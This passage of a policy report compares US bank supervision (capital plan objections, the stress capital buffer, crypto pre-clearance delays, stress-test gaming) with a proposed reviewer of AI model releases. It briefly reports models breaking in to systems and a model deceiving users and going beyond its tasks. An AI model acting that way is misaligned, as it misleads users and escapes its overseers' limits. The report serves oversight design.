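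At an assumed $500,000 per person for pay and overheads, 87 people would cost about $44 million a year, not including computing power for tests. That is less than half of what one bank told GAO it spent on stress testing. Finding qualified staff would be harder than funding them. Two banks told GAO that too few people had the skills for stress testing, and a reviewer of AI models would compete for staff with the developers it reviews.

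## Deciding to object, attach conditions or let a plan through

After its teams finished their review, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors could object to a bank's plan, let it through, or issue a conditional non-objection, which allowed the bank to pay its planned dividends while it fixed named faults by a deadline.

The table shows how many times the Federal Reserve gave each answer from 2012, the first round under the capital plan rule, to 2019. The counts come from the results it published each year, beginning with *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2012* (2012).

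| Year | Firms reviewed | Objections over capital | Objections over planning | Conditional non-objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 19 | 4 | Not published | Not published |
| 2013 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2014 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2015 | 31 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2016 | 33 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2017 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2018 | 35 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2019 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ally Financial appears in both objection columns for 2013 because it failed on both grounds. The 2012 count is less certain than the others because that year's results paper gave each firm's projected ratios but not the decision on its plan. Four firms' projected ratios fell below at least one minimum. Insurance Journal (2012) listed Ally, Citigroup, MetLife and SunTrust as the four that did not pass, and reported Citigroup's statement that the Federal Reserve had objected to its plan.

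By this count, the Federal Reserve objected to 16 of 218 plans, or about 7%, and attached conditions to nine others. It did not object to any plan on capital grounds after 2014.

Foreign banks and newcomers did worst on planning. Eight of the 11 objections on planning grounds went to the US arms of foreign banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014), three of the four firms that failed on planning that year were new to the review, although only 12 of the 30 firms reviewed were new.

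Objections became rarer partly because banks got better at planning and partly because the Federal Reserve applied the planning test to fewer of them. It applied the test to only 13 of 34 firms in 2017 (Federal Reserve, 2017) and 18 of 35 in 2018 (Federal Reserve, 2018).

### Lowering payouts before the decision

In 2012 a bank could reduce its planned payouts only after receiving an objection. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2013* (2013) introduced the one-time chance to reduce them before the decision.

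The chance to submit a reduced payout plan probably explains why objections over capital almost disappeared. Banks used it to pass at least 11 times between 2013 and 2018. In 2013, for example, American Express raised its lowest projected capital ratio from 4.97%, just under the 5% minimum, to 6.42%. Only two firms drew an objection over capital in those years. Ally's lowest projected ratio in 2013 was below 2%, too low for a smaller payout to bring it up to the minimum. Zions, a regional bank, had a lowest projected ratio of 4.4% in 2014 and did not submit a reduced plan.

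The Federal Reserve published the capital ratios under both the original and the reduced plans, so investors could see which banks had asked for too much. It got the banks to keep the extra capital it wanted without having to refuse any of them.

Three firms fell below a minimum capital requirement in 2018 but still received conditional non-objections. According to the Federal Reserve's *Quantitative Assessment Framework and Summary of Results*, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley fell short on two ratios of capital to assets not weighted for risk, even after cutting their planned payouts. State Street's lowest common equity ratio was 4.0%, against a minimum of 4.5%.

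The Federal Reserve explained that a new tax law had caused a one-time fall in the firms' capital but would raise their later profits. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley agreed to limit their payouts to roughly the level of recent years. State Street only had to improve how it managed and analysed its exposure to trading partners.

The tax explanation is less convincing for State Street, because the Federal Reserve said in its press release that large losses there came from the assumed default of the bank's biggest trading partner. State Street missed its minimum by about as much as Zions had in 2014, yet the Federal Reserve objected only to Zions's plan. The rule allowed but did not require it to object when a ratio was too low, so the Federal Reserve had discretion even on the numerical test.

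### What an objection did

After an objection, a bank could not pay dividends or buy back shares unless the Federal Reserve told it in writing that it did not object to that payment. The Federal Reserve kept the power to stop payouts altogether, but it wrote in 2014 that it had typically let banks continue them at the previous year's level, without any increase, because they had been modest.

The Federal Reserve also announced each objection and gave its reasons, usually in a paragraph or two. The publicity was itself a penalty for the banks. In 2012, for example, shares in Citigroup, MetLife and SunTrust each fell more than 3% in after-hours trading once the results were out.

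The bank then had to write a new plan. In 2012 it had 30 days to do so, which might be enough time to reduce a share buyback but not to rebuild a risk department. By 2014 the Federal Reserve expected a new plan only after the bank had made substantial corrections, and by 2016 the bank could choose whether to file one before the next annual round.

The Federal Reserve reviewed the same firm again after 15 of the objections, and in 11 of those cases it cleared the firm the next year. Two of those clearances came in 2017, after it had exempted many firms from the planning test, so they are weak evidence that the firms had fixed their problems. The sixteenth objection was to MetLife, mainly an insurer, which was no longer in the review by 2013.

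Conditional non-objections have a better record. None of the eight issued from 2013 to 2018 was followed by an objection in the next yearly round. These cases were milder to begin with, so the record does not prove that the conditions worked.

The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2016* (2016) criticised Morgan Stanley's stress scenarios for not reflecting the firm's particular risks, and found weaknesses in its models and controls. The firm had until 29 December to file a new plan. In March 2017 the Federal Reserve (2017) said it would keep assessing the fixes in that year's review, and in June it cleared the firm without conditions.

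### Citigroup in 2014

The Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's capital plan in 2014 even though the bank's lowest projected capital ratio, 6.5%, was 1.5 percentage points above the minimum. It objected because Citigroup could not adequately project revenue and losses under stress for important parts of its global operations, and because the bank's own scenarios did not cover the full range of its business.

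The Federal Reserve wrote that it would not have objected to Citigroup's plan over any single fault, but that together the faults made the bank's planning unreliable. It added that it had raised its expectations for the largest firms and had already told Citigroup to improve in some of these areas.

The Fed's rejection of Citigroup's capital plan blocked a $6.4 billion buyback and a rise in the yearly dividend from 4 cents a share to 20 cents, according to Trefis' *Why The Fed Rejected Citigroup's Capital Plan* (2014). Because the money stayed in the bank, shareholders only had to wait for it.

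Citigroup passed without conditions in 2015. The quick turnaround suggests the objection made managers give the work more attention, though a bank whose examiners were already criticizing it might have made the same changes anyway.

The case also shows why banks found the planning test hard to predict. Citigroup knew about some of the faults but had no way to calculate how many would add up to a failure.

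### Santander's three failures

The US arm of the Spanish bank Santander failed the Federal Reserve's capital plan review in 2014, 2015 and 2016 because of weaknesses in its planning. In 2014 the Fed found faults in governance, internal controls, risk management, information systems and the assumptions behind the plan. In 2015 it found "widespread and critical deficiencies", according to MarketWatch's *Bank Of America Will Have To Resubmit Capital Plan To Fed* (2015).

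By 2016 Santander had improved some of its methods for projecting losses and revenue, but not its risk measurement or internal controls. Its capital was never the problem, and that year the Federal Reserve projected that a severe recession would lower Santander's capital ratio only from 12.0% to 11.9%.

In a statement quoted in Banker & Tradesman's *30 US Bank Holding Companies Pass Fed's Latest Stress Test*, Santander acknowledged that its planning, controls and governance needed further improvement. For three years it could pay its parent only what the Federal Reserve allowed. The veto may have put less pressure on Santander than on Citigroup, because Santander's US arm had no publicly traded shares of its own that could fall after a failure.

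Santander passed in 2017 without having its planning tested. The Federal Reserve had classed it as "large and noncomplex" in the 2016 results, and in January 2017 it exempted all such firms from the planning test. It based the exemption on the good record of most of these firms, though Santander had failed seven months earlier. Examiners could still press Santander to improve, but they could no longer use the yearly veto to do so.

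### Bank of America's error

Bank of America's original 2014 plan fell below two minimum ratios. The bank reduced its planned payouts, and the Federal Reserve let the revised plan through in March.

A month later the bank disclosed that it had overstated its capital by about $4 billion through an error involving notes it took on when it bought the investment bank Merrill Lynch in 2009. The Federal Reserve made it submit a new plan and suspend both a planned $4 billion buyback and a planned increase in its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 5 cents. In August the Federal Reserve cleared a revised plan with the dividend increase but no buyback.

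The error had gone undetected through years of examinations and a stress test that started from the bank's own figures. Other banks also filed wrong numbers. BB&T revised its calculation of risk-weighted assets in March 2013, after the Federal Reserve had collected the data for that year's test. In 2015 four firms submitted incorrect data, and the Federal Reserve (2015) had to publish corrected results, which were higher for all four.

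The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2015* (2015) gave Bank of America a conditional non-objection because of weaknesses in its loss and revenue models and its internal controls. The bank had until 30 September to submit a new plan. The Federal Reserve (2015) cleared that plan on 10 December, saying that the bank had made progress.

A reviewer of AI models would also need the power to suspend a clearance when the facts behind it turn out to be wrong. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models in July 2026 and found a fourth in August. If a reviewer had cleared a release based on the July disclosure, it would have had to decide whether the fourth incident changed its decision. It would also have to treat developers that report their own errors more gently than those that hide them, or developers would report few errors.

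### Why the Federal Reserve gave up the planning veto

In March 2019 the Federal Reserve decided to phase out objections over firms' capital planning. It explained in its Federal Register notice that these objections had served their original purpose. Most firms had met its expectations or come close in the 2018 round, and the Federal Reserve had created a new rating system that would let supervisors judge capital planning year-round.

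Commenters who wanted ordinary supervision to replace the veto also cited the large amounts of capital firms had raised since 2011. Two commenters wanted to keep the veto, and Governor Lael Brainard dissented from the decision.

A firm stopped being subject to objection once it had faced the planning test for four years in a row and passed in the fourth. If it failed in the fourth year, it remained subject to objection until it passed. For nearly all other firms, the power to object ended after 2020. In the last full round, the Federal Reserve (2019) objected to none of the 18 firms and told only the US arm of Credit Suisse to fix limited weaknesses.

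The Federal Reserve's reasoning is partly inconsistent. It credited the veto with improving banks' planning, and kept it for newer firms to give them more time to improve. If the threat of an objection had produced the improvement, removing that threat could let standards slip again. Only nine months earlier, the Federal Reserve had objected to the plan of Deutsche Bank's US arm because of material weaknesses in the firm's data and controls.

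But the veto had drawbacks that ordinary supervision avoids. The Federal Reserve had to announce its decision publicly on a fixed date, even when a bank was halfway through fixing a problem. After giving up the veto, the Federal Reserve could still lower a bank's rating, order it to reduce payouts or take enforcement action, but examiners had to start a separate action to block a payout that an objection would have stopped automatically.

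### The stress capital buffer

A year later the Federal Reserve also gave up objections over capital. The rule adopted by the Federal Reserve (2020) replaced the yearly decision with a stress capital buffer, an extra amount of capital that a bank must hold above the legal minimum at all times if it wants to make payouts freely. The stress test determines the size of the buffer:

buffer = (starting ratio − lowest ratio in the stress test) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

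The buffer cannot be less than 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and the largest banks must hold further buffers on top.

The bank in the earlier example has $120 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets. The imagined recession lowers its ratio by 5 points, from 12% to 7%. If it plans dividends of $2 billion a quarter, they total $8 billion over four quarters and add 0.8 points to the buffer. Its buffer is therefore 5.8%, and it needs a ratio of 4.5% + 5.8% = 10.3%.

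With a ratio of 12%, the bank has $17 billion to spare. It can spend this on buybacks without anyone's approval, even if they were not in its plan. If its ratio falls below 10.3%, automatic limits on payouts and bonuses begin, and they tighten as the ratio falls further. Below 5.95%, the bank is in the bottom quarter of its buffer and needs the Federal Reserve's approval for any payout.

This bank planned to pay out $32 billion by the worst quarter. To pass under the old test, it would have needed a starting ratio of 12.7%: 4.5% for the minimum, 5 points for losses and 3.2 points for payouts. The new requirement is lower because it counts only a year of dividends and leaves out buybacks.

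Some commenters wanted the Federal Reserve to keep assuming nine quarters of dividends and buybacks, because certain banks had continued these payouts well into the 2008 crisis. Brainard dissented again, arguing that the rule would let large banks reduce their capital. The rule's defenders could reply that the automatic limits would stop payouts as a bank weakened, whereas under the old test the Federal Reserve assumed payouts would continue.

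Since the change, a bank that does badly in the yearly stress test gets a higher capital requirement instead of a public refusal, and it can work out for itself how much it may pay out. But the formula reflects only what the test measures, so it would not have detected that Citigroup's scenarios left out part of its business.

### Graded answers for AI releases

An AI reviewer would likewise need options between a full release and a ban. Some of these have rough precedents in the American cases of June and July 2026.

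| Answer to a bank | Equivalent for a model | Precedent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-objection | General release | GPT-5.6 on 9 July |
| Non-objection after the bank lowers payouts | Release with fewer tools or users, chosen by the developer after early test results | None documented |
| Conditional non-objection | Release now, with a deadline for fixing named faults | None |
| Objection, with named payouts allowed | Access for named customers only | Mythos 5 from 26 June |
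| Objection, with last year's payouts allowed | New model blocked, older ones stay on sale | Fable 5 until 30 June |

The most useful option to copy would be letting a developer reduce its plan before the reviewer decides. If a model failed a test of cyber abilities, its developer could remove the model's access to outside computers or restrict the model to vetted security firms. Publishing both the original and the reduced plan would discourage developers from asking for too much.

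Conditional release is riskier for AI than for banks. If a bank fails to fix its planning within six months, the Federal Reserve can stop the next dividend, and the bank still has most of its capital. But users can exploit a dangerous fault in a released model while the developer is still fixing it. A reviewer should therefore approve a model with conditions only if its faults, such as poor documentation, don't themselves create a serious danger and the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once the weights are published.

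A refusal also does more harm to a developer than to a bank. Citigroup kept the $6.4 billion it could not pay out, but a model held back for a year would probably be outdated before it reached a customer. Santander failed on planning for three years. No developer could survive that long without a release, so the reviewer would face heavy pressure to find a condition that would let the release go ahead.

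As with the stress capital buffer, a reviewer could avoid some of these decisions by setting standing requirements with automatic consequences. To use illustrative figures, a developer's filter might have to stop 99% of a standard set of attacks, which the reviewer updates and runs every month. Below 99%, the developer could not accept new users for the model's riskiest functions, and below 95%, only vetted customers could use those functions. Such a rule would restrict access in response to a new way around the filter without waiting for a hearing or an emergency letter. It would work only for dangers that the reviewer can test repeatedly, and the reviewer would still need to use qualitative judgment.

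### Whether an outside reviewer would have the evidence to refuse

Some refusals would rest on judgment rather than on a failed minimum requirement. For example, a developer's own tests before launch might show that a new model deceives users more often than its predecessor did and sometimes goes beyond the tasks users give it.

This resembled the Citigroup objection more than a failed capital ratio, because there was no public minimum for honesty and OpenAI judged the results against a standard it had written. OpenAI has not published how far the model fell short, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was close.

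No outside reviewer in the United States or the European Union has both the evidence to justify refusing a model's release and clear power to refuse it beforehand. CAISI can test a model but not block it, and the European Commission can intervene only after release.

A resident team with access like METR's at Anthropic could read the test results and the transcripts behind them. It would also need earlier models' results on the same tests to see whether deception had increased. If it worked with several developers, it could compare the new model with rival models already on sale, as the Federal Reserve's specialist teams compared banks. With that evidence, the team could plausibly justify a refusal, though it would have to defend the choice of tests and the pass mark if the developer disagreed.

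A veto would change the outcome only if the developer would otherwise release the model, perhaps because a rival had just launched a stronger one.

A reviewer that saw only the models submitted for release would not see those that developers had shelved. It would miss useful evidence of how much risk each developer is willing to accept, and could not notice if that threshold later changed. If developers had to report each model they shelved on safety grounds, along with the test results behind the decision, the reviewer could judge the next release against that record.

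## Deadlines, silence and delay

A reviewer can also block a plan by not answering. The Federal Reserve decided on capital plans by a fixed date each year. US supervisors set no such date when they reviewed banks' cryptocurrency plans between 2021 and 2025, and many of the banks gave up.

### The capital plan calendar

For the 2019 review, the Federal Reserve published its scenarios on 5 February, required banks to file their plans by 5 April, and announced its decisions on 27 June. Banks had 59 days to finish their plans after seeing the scenarios, and the Federal Reserve took 83 days to review them. Its rule required a decision by 30 June (31 March until 2015), and the Federal Reserve met the deadline every year from 2012 to 2019.

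A bank that had to file a new plan could expect an answer within 75 days. Bank of America's answer in 2015 came 71 days after its refiling deadline.

If the Federal Reserve had missed its deadline, banks would still have needed its permission to pay out. But each non-objection covered only four quarters, so a late decision would have left every large bank without permission for its next dividend at once. The Federal Reserve would have had to explain that to investors, so it had a strong reason to finish on time.

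AI developers release each model when it is ready, so a reviewer could not put all releases on one calendar. It could, however, schedule yearly reviews of every developer's risk management on one calendar.

### The OCC's requirement of November 2021

Between July 2020 and January 2021, the OCC published three letters confirming that national banks could offer certain cryptocurrency services. Banks could hold customers' digital keys and the dollars that back a stablecoin, a digital coin designed to keep a steady value. They could also make payments over a blockchain, a transaction record shared among many computers. Under the letters, supervisors would review these services in ordinary examinations.

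The OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1179* (2021) moved the review to before launch. A bank now had to describe its plan in writing and wait for a written non-objection. Banks that already offered such services could continue.

To get the non-objection, a bank had to show that it could measure and control risks such as hacking, fraud and sudden withdrawals, and that it understood the laws on money laundering, securities and consumer protection. The letter set no minimum result and gave supervisors no deadline. It argued that a bank cannot legally carry out an activity unless it can do so safely. On that reasoning, a bank that had not yet satisfied its supervisor had no clear right to start.

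Banks made 21 formal requests over two years. The OCC published a list of them in November 2025, and ABA Banking Journal's *OCC releases correspondence on crypto activities* (2025) notes that it removed the banks' names from the letters. Ledger Insights' *OCC allows banks to hold crypto for gas* sorts the outcomes:

| Outcome | Requests | What the banks had proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-objection | 9 | Blockchains that only approved participants can join |
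| Withdrawn by the bank | 8 | Cryptocurrency and stablecoin services |
| No non-objection needed | 4 | Services with no direct use of a blockchain |

The OCC granted nine of the 17 requests that needed an answer. It neither granted nor formally refused the other eight, all of which involved cryptocurrency or stablecoins. Ledger Insights inferred from the dates and descriptions that all nine non-objections went to two banks, Citi and JPMorgan.

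The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which advises banks on such requests, called the process opaque and slow in *Gas Included* (2025), but gave no waiting times. It also noted that the list omits informal requests. A bank that informally asked its examiners and got a discouraging reply would probably never have filed, so the figure of 21 understates the interest.

Each answer applied only to the bank that had asked. The OCC's *Summary of Interpretive Letter 1179 Requests* still warns other banks not to rely on it. Davis Wright Tremaine argued that general guidance would have produced more consistent controls and saved supervisors from answering the same question several times.

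### The FDIC's pause letters

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. In April 2022 it asked those banks to report any crypto activity they had begun or intended to begin, and promised them feedback "in a timely manner". Formally, the banks only had to notify the FDIC, but in March it had begun sending some of them letters asking them to pause their plans, or not to expand existing services, until it had reviewed the activity.

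By May 2023, the FDIC had sent 25 letters asking 24 banks to pause crypto activity. That was about a quarter as many banks as the 96 it knew in January 2023 to be interested in crypto or already active in it.

The FDIC (2025) released the letters after a lawsuit. One of them shows how a review could drag on for a bank that wanted to let customers buy, hold and sell Bitcoin through a mobile app.

- **6 May 2021:** the bank presented the plan to FDIC staff.
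- **April to June 2022:** it gave them an update and two sets of documents.
- **2 August 2022:** it told them that the project had moved from development to testing.
- **6 October 2022:** the FDIC sent a further list of questions.
- **21 October 2022:** the FDIC asked the bank not to offer the service until the review was complete, and gave no date for that.

More than 17 months passed between the first meeting and the FDIC's request that the bank wait. The bank was still developing the service for most of that period, so the FDIC did not cause all of the delay. But the FDIC had already had the bank's June documents for four months when it made the request.

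*FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), a report by the FDIC's inspector general, found that the FDIC had set no expected time for reviewing information from banks it had asked to pause, and had not defined what would count as the end of a review. When one bank asked for approval of its plans, the FDIC replied that its procedure "does not provide for the issuance of an FDIC non-objection". It still asked the bank not to proceed until it received feedback, so the bank had to wait without knowing what form the answer would take.

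At the request of FDIC managers, the public version of the evaluation leaves out how many paused banks had received feedback by August 2023. The FDIC told the inspector general that most of them were no longer pursuing crypto because of market conditions. It said that some of the banks still without feedback had dropped their plans, some had not sent the information it wanted, some had changed their proposals, and others had complex plans that staff were still reviewing.

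Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, gave a harsher account when he released another 175 documents in February 2025. According to the FDIC, he described repeated requests for information and "multi-month periods of silence", after which "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying". Hill had long criticised the policy, so the inspector general's finding is the stronger evidence. The two accounts of why banks gave up are compatible, because a bank has less reason to put up with a long review when the market it hopes to enter is collapsing.

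### The Federal Reserve's two letters

In an August 2022 letter, the Federal Reserve told the banks it supervised to notify it before starting any crypto activity. In a second letter a year later, it required its state-chartered banks to get a written non-objection before issuing, holding or trading "dollar tokens", its name for stablecoins tied to the dollar. Winston & Strawn's *Federal Reserve Withdraws Crypto-Asset Guidance* (2025) says the two letters constrained these banks for more than two years.

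Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2025) saw a coordinated attack on the industry and argued that the letters and an earlier policy statement amounted to a ban in practice. They also complained that banks faced closer monitoring even after receiving a non-objection. This complaint is weaker than the one about delay, because a reviewer that allows something new has good reason to monitor it.

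### The supervisors' case for caution

Supervisors had reason to be wary. The total market value of crypto assets rose from about $132 billion in January 2019 to $3 trillion in November 2021, then fell to $1.2 trillion by April 2023. In its reply to the inspector general, the FDIC listed the collapse of the stablecoin TerraUSD in May 2022, three large bankruptcies that July and the bankruptcy of the exchange FTX in November. Some customers could not withdraw their money. At least one of the bankrupt firms had wrongly told customers that federal deposit insurance covered their funds.

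FTX went bankrupt three weeks after the FDIC asked the bank to delay launching its Bitcoin app. If the bank had launched it that autumn, its first customers would have been buying Bitcoin during a market panic.

Two banks with many crypto customers then closed in March 2023. Silvergate, a California bank that served crypto exchanges, lost about two thirds of its crypto customers' deposits in the last quarter of 2022 and announced in March that it would wind itself down. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank four days later. The cause of Signature's failure is disputed. The House Financial Services Committee cites testimony from Adrienne Harris, who led the New York regulator at the time, that crypto customers had withdrawn money only in proportion to their share of deposits.

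These closures support caution about relying on crypto firms for deposits. They are weaker evidence about most of the services under review, because keeping a customer's digital keys does not expose a bank to the same kind of run.

Caution also does not explain the silence, because a supervisor worried about a volatile market could have refused the requests or told banks to reapply in a year. A pause is most useful when the reviewer uses it to learn what it needs to know, but the inspector general found that more than a year after the FDIC began pausing banks, it had identified many risks and had not finished assessing how serious any of them were.

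### The withdrawal in 2025

All three agencies dropped their requirements within seven weeks. The OCC (2025) did so on 7 March in Interpretive Letter 1183. It explained that its supervisors had gained enough experience with these activities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Rescinds Required Supervisory "Non-Objection" Preclearance for Permissible Crypto-Related Activities* (2025). Later that month, the FDIC issued a letter that lets banks proceed without its prior approval, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported. The Federal Reserve (2025) withdrew both of its letters on 24 April.

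The OCC's explanation is hard to reconcile with its record. It had not let any bank start a cryptocurrency or stablecoin service under the 2021 letter, so the requests had given it little experience with them. The agencies had also changed leaders after the 2024 election.

Interest from firms has since grown. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, said in 2026 that the agency had received 40 applications for new bank charters in about 18 months, 23 of them involving digital assets, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Charter applications differ from requests by existing banks, and Congress had since passed a law on stablecoins. Still, the figures suggest that the earlier regime held back more firms than the 21 formal requests indicate.

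A reviewer that does not answer risks losing its veto. The agencies had imposed the crypto requirements by letter, without a vote in Congress, so new leaders could cancel them just as easily. The banks that had waited for answers had no reason to defend the requirements.

### Waiting for approval of a risk model

Slow reviews can also keep faulty systems in use, as the European Banking Authority found with corrections to banks' risk models. Until the supervisor permits the corrected version, the bank measures its risk with the old one.

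When a banking group has supervisors in several countries, EU law sets them a target of six months to agree on whether the group may use its own models. If they cannot agree, the lead supervisor decides alone. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, is the lead supervisor for many of these groups.

Six months is tolerable for a mortgage model that a bank may use for a decade, but it would be far too long for most AI models.

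### AI release dates and the 30-day window

Between 9 June and the end of July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released at least one new model or family of models. Three releases in 52 days would be about 21 a year, close to the 20 major releases a year in the middle staffing estimate above. The figure of 21 is a minimum based on a short period, and it leaves out other developers and all smaller updates.

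A developer that releases four models a year has about 91 days between them. If it stops work and waits 30 days for each review, it spends a third of its time waiting. It loses less time if the reviewer tests a nearly finished model while the developer completes its own checks.

Outside testing has no standard length. US officials had about six weeks with GPT-5.6 before its general release, while METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a developer had held back a finished model for an assessment of that length, its next model would have been due two weeks later.

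Thirty days is probably enough to run a prepared set of tests on one kind of danger, such as the cyber abilities that Executive Order 14409 covers. It is too short to learn how a developer monitors its systems or whether its staff follow their own rules. A reviewer could have a resident team do that slower work between releases and use the 30 days only for what is new in the model. The Federal Reserve was able to decide on 18 to 35 banks in under three months partly because its examiners had been inside them all year.

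### How a small shortage of staff becomes a long delay

Suppose a reviewer has three teams, and each completes 12 reviews a year, about one a month. Together they clear 36. If developers make 40 requests a year, the backlog grows by four every year even though nobody is idle. A new request has to wait for the backlog ahead of it:

wait in days = (requests in the backlog ÷ 36) × 365

| End of year | Backlog | Wait before the review starts | Total with a 30-day review |
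|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 41 days | 71 days |
| 2 | 8 | 81 days | 111 days |
| 3 | 12 | 122 days | 152 days |
| 5 | 20 | 203 days | 233 days |

After one year, the reviewer takes more than twice as long as a 30-day deadline allows. After five years, a model would wait almost eight months, and its developer would probably have a successor ready by then.

A fourth team would raise capacity to 48 reviews a year. The backlog would then shrink by eight requests a year, so clearing 20 would take two and a half years. It is much better to hire early than to catch up later. Without a fourth team, the reviewer could move minor changes to the notice class, but removing five requests a year would leave 35, which would only just stop the backlog from growing.

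Requests also arrive in clusters, because developers respond to each other's releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 17 days before OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 preview. If five developers filed in the same week, three teams could start on three of the models right away, and the other two models would wait a month even with no backlog.

Withdrawals can hide the fact that a reviewer is falling behind. If developers withdrew four requests a year, the backlog in the example would stop growing and the reviewer would appear to be keeping pace. The eight withdrawn crypto requests had the same effect on the OCC's list, which contains no refusals. A reviewer should therefore publish how many requests developers withdraw and how long each had been pending.

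### Rules for a missed deadline

A deadline means little unless the rule also settles what happens when the reviewer misses it. Bank law offers several models.

| Rule | Result of a missed deadline | Bank example | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | The firm may go ahead | 15 days' notice of a payout slightly above plan | A dangerous plan goes ahead unread |
| Deemed refusal | The firm has a refusal it can challenge | None among the reviews described here | A sound plan fails because nobody read it |
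| Limited extension | The reviewer gets more time if it gives reasons | Buying control of a US bank | Extensions become routine |
| Transfer | Another official decides | Models of cross-border EU banking groups | The person who decides knows less about the case |
| No deadline | The firm keeps waiting | The crypto reviews | The reviewer never has to decide |

Deemed approval puts pressure on the reviewer to decide in time, but a reviewer that is running out of time may refuse a plan it has not understood, just to keep it from going ahead. Deemed refusal removes that danger, but also most of the reviewer's reason to hurry. It is still better for the firm than an open-ended wait, because the firm knows on a set date that it has been refused and can appeal or change its plan.

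Buyers of US banks face a combination of these rules. A buyer seeking control of a bank must give the supervisor 60 days' notice. The supervisor can extend this by 30 days at its discretion, then twice more, by up to 45 days each time, on grounds listed in the law, such as missing information. After at most 180 days, the buyer may proceed unless the supervisor has objected.

The best rule for an AI release depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 more days, and each day of delay costs the developer and its customers $10 million, or $300 million in all. If there is a 1% chance that the unread part of the file contains evidence of a serious danger, waiting is worthwhile when the harm would exceed $30 billion, since 1% of that is $300 million. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the probability with much confidence. But the calculation shows why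 one default should not cover every request, since a new tool that the developer can switch off within minutes could do far less harm than published weights.

Deemed approval would therefore suit changes in the notice class. For a new base model or the publication of weights, the reviewer could have 30 days, plus one 30-day extension if it gave written reasons naming the test or document still outstanding. If it had not decided by then, the request would count as refused and go straight to a senior official, who would have to confirm or reverse the refusal within a week. A developer would wait at most 67 days for a decision.

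The rule must also specify when the review period starts. After the inspector general's criticism, the FDIC agreed to set expected times for its answers, but it would count them from the date it judged that it had received enough information. A supervisor with that power can postpone its own deadline by asking another question. An AI reviewer could instead have five working days to list everything missing from a file. The review period would start once the developer had supplied those items, and later questions would not stop it unless the developer had changed the model or withheld something important.

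## How firms game the review

A reviewer relies partly on figures that the firm produces, so a firm can sometimes get a better result without becoming safer. Banks can usually defend each choice of test or model on its own, which makes intent hard to prove. The best evidence comes from cases in which two people or two models assessed the same loan or portfolio, but there was something to gain from a low figure in only one of the assessments.

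### Mild self-tests

A bank also had to pass its own stress tests to avoid an objection over capital. It ran the official severe recession scenario through its own models, along with another scenario it had designed to test its particular weaknesses.

According to GAO, this rule encouraged banks to design mild scenarios, because a bank that designed a severe one might fail it and lose its dividend. From 2013 to 2015, the banks' own tests produced higher capital ratios than the Federal Reserve's tests in a large majority of cases. The average gap was between 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points. A bank that the Federal Reserve projected at 4.4%, just below a 4.5% minimum, might therefore have projected its own ratio at 5% to 6.6%.

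The gap alone does not prove manipulation. A bank could assume in its own scenario that it would cut dividends as the recession deepened, while the Federal Reserve assumed that the bank would keep paying them. If a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets cancelled $10 billion of payouts, its capital ratio would end up one percentage point higher with the same losses. But banks also got milder results from the official scenario, where they could not assume such cuts. They may have known their borrowers better than the Federal Reserve did, or they may have chosen models that produced favorable results.

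Federal Reserve staff accepted that banks had an incentive to make their own tests lenient, but thought supervisors could catch this when they judged a bank's planning. GAO answered that stress testing involves so much judgment that a bank could make subtle changes without visibly breaking any standard. The staff had also said that banks did not have to publish the results of their own scenarios because doing so might lead them to aim for good results instead of looking for their worst risks. GAO pointed out that using those results to decide on dividends created much the same temptation.

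An AI developer that chooses its own tests is in a similar position. It can leave out a kind of attack, give the model too little time or too few tools to reveal its full capabilities, or stop testing once the results are acceptable. A reviewer could reduce the temptation by basing the pass mark only on tests it runs itself, and judging the developer's tests by how hard the developer searched for faults. The developer would still have to fix a serious fault, but finding it would count as evidence of good testing.

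### Models fitted to each year's scenario

Banks in the European Union had more to gain from a favorable model. Each bank ran the same scenario through its own models, and supervisors used the resulting projections to help set its capital requirements. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 stress tests to see whether banks had changed their models in ways that benefited them.

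They did not have the models themselves. But the European Banking Authority publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan and year, so they could estimate how each bank's projections responded to economic growth, unemployment and inflation. Their equation has this form:

log(loss rate ÷ (1 − loss rate)) = a + b × (state of the economy)

Here a reflects the bank's general level of projected losses, and b is how sharply those losses change with the economy. Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated the equation separately for each test. They could then apply a bank's 2014 model to the 2016 scenario, or its 2016 model to the 2014 scenario, and see how the change of model had affected projected losses.

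For example, suppose a bank estimates its loan losses with a simple formula that weights unemployment and output. In the 2014 scenario, unemployment rises by 5 points and output falls by 2%, while in the 2016 scenario, unemployment rises by 2 points and output falls by 5%. The bank changes the weights between the two tests.

| Formula for losses, as a share of loans | 2014 scenario | 2016 scenario |
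|---|---|---|
| 2014 model: 0.2 × rise in unemployment + 0.6 × fall in output | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 2016 model: 0.6 × rise in unemployment + 0.2 × fall in output | 3.4% | 2.2% |

Neither model is milder overall, but the bank uses each one in the year when it gives lower losses, so the bank reports losses of 2.2% both times. The new scenario should have raised its losses by 1.2 percentage points, but the change of model cancelled the increase.

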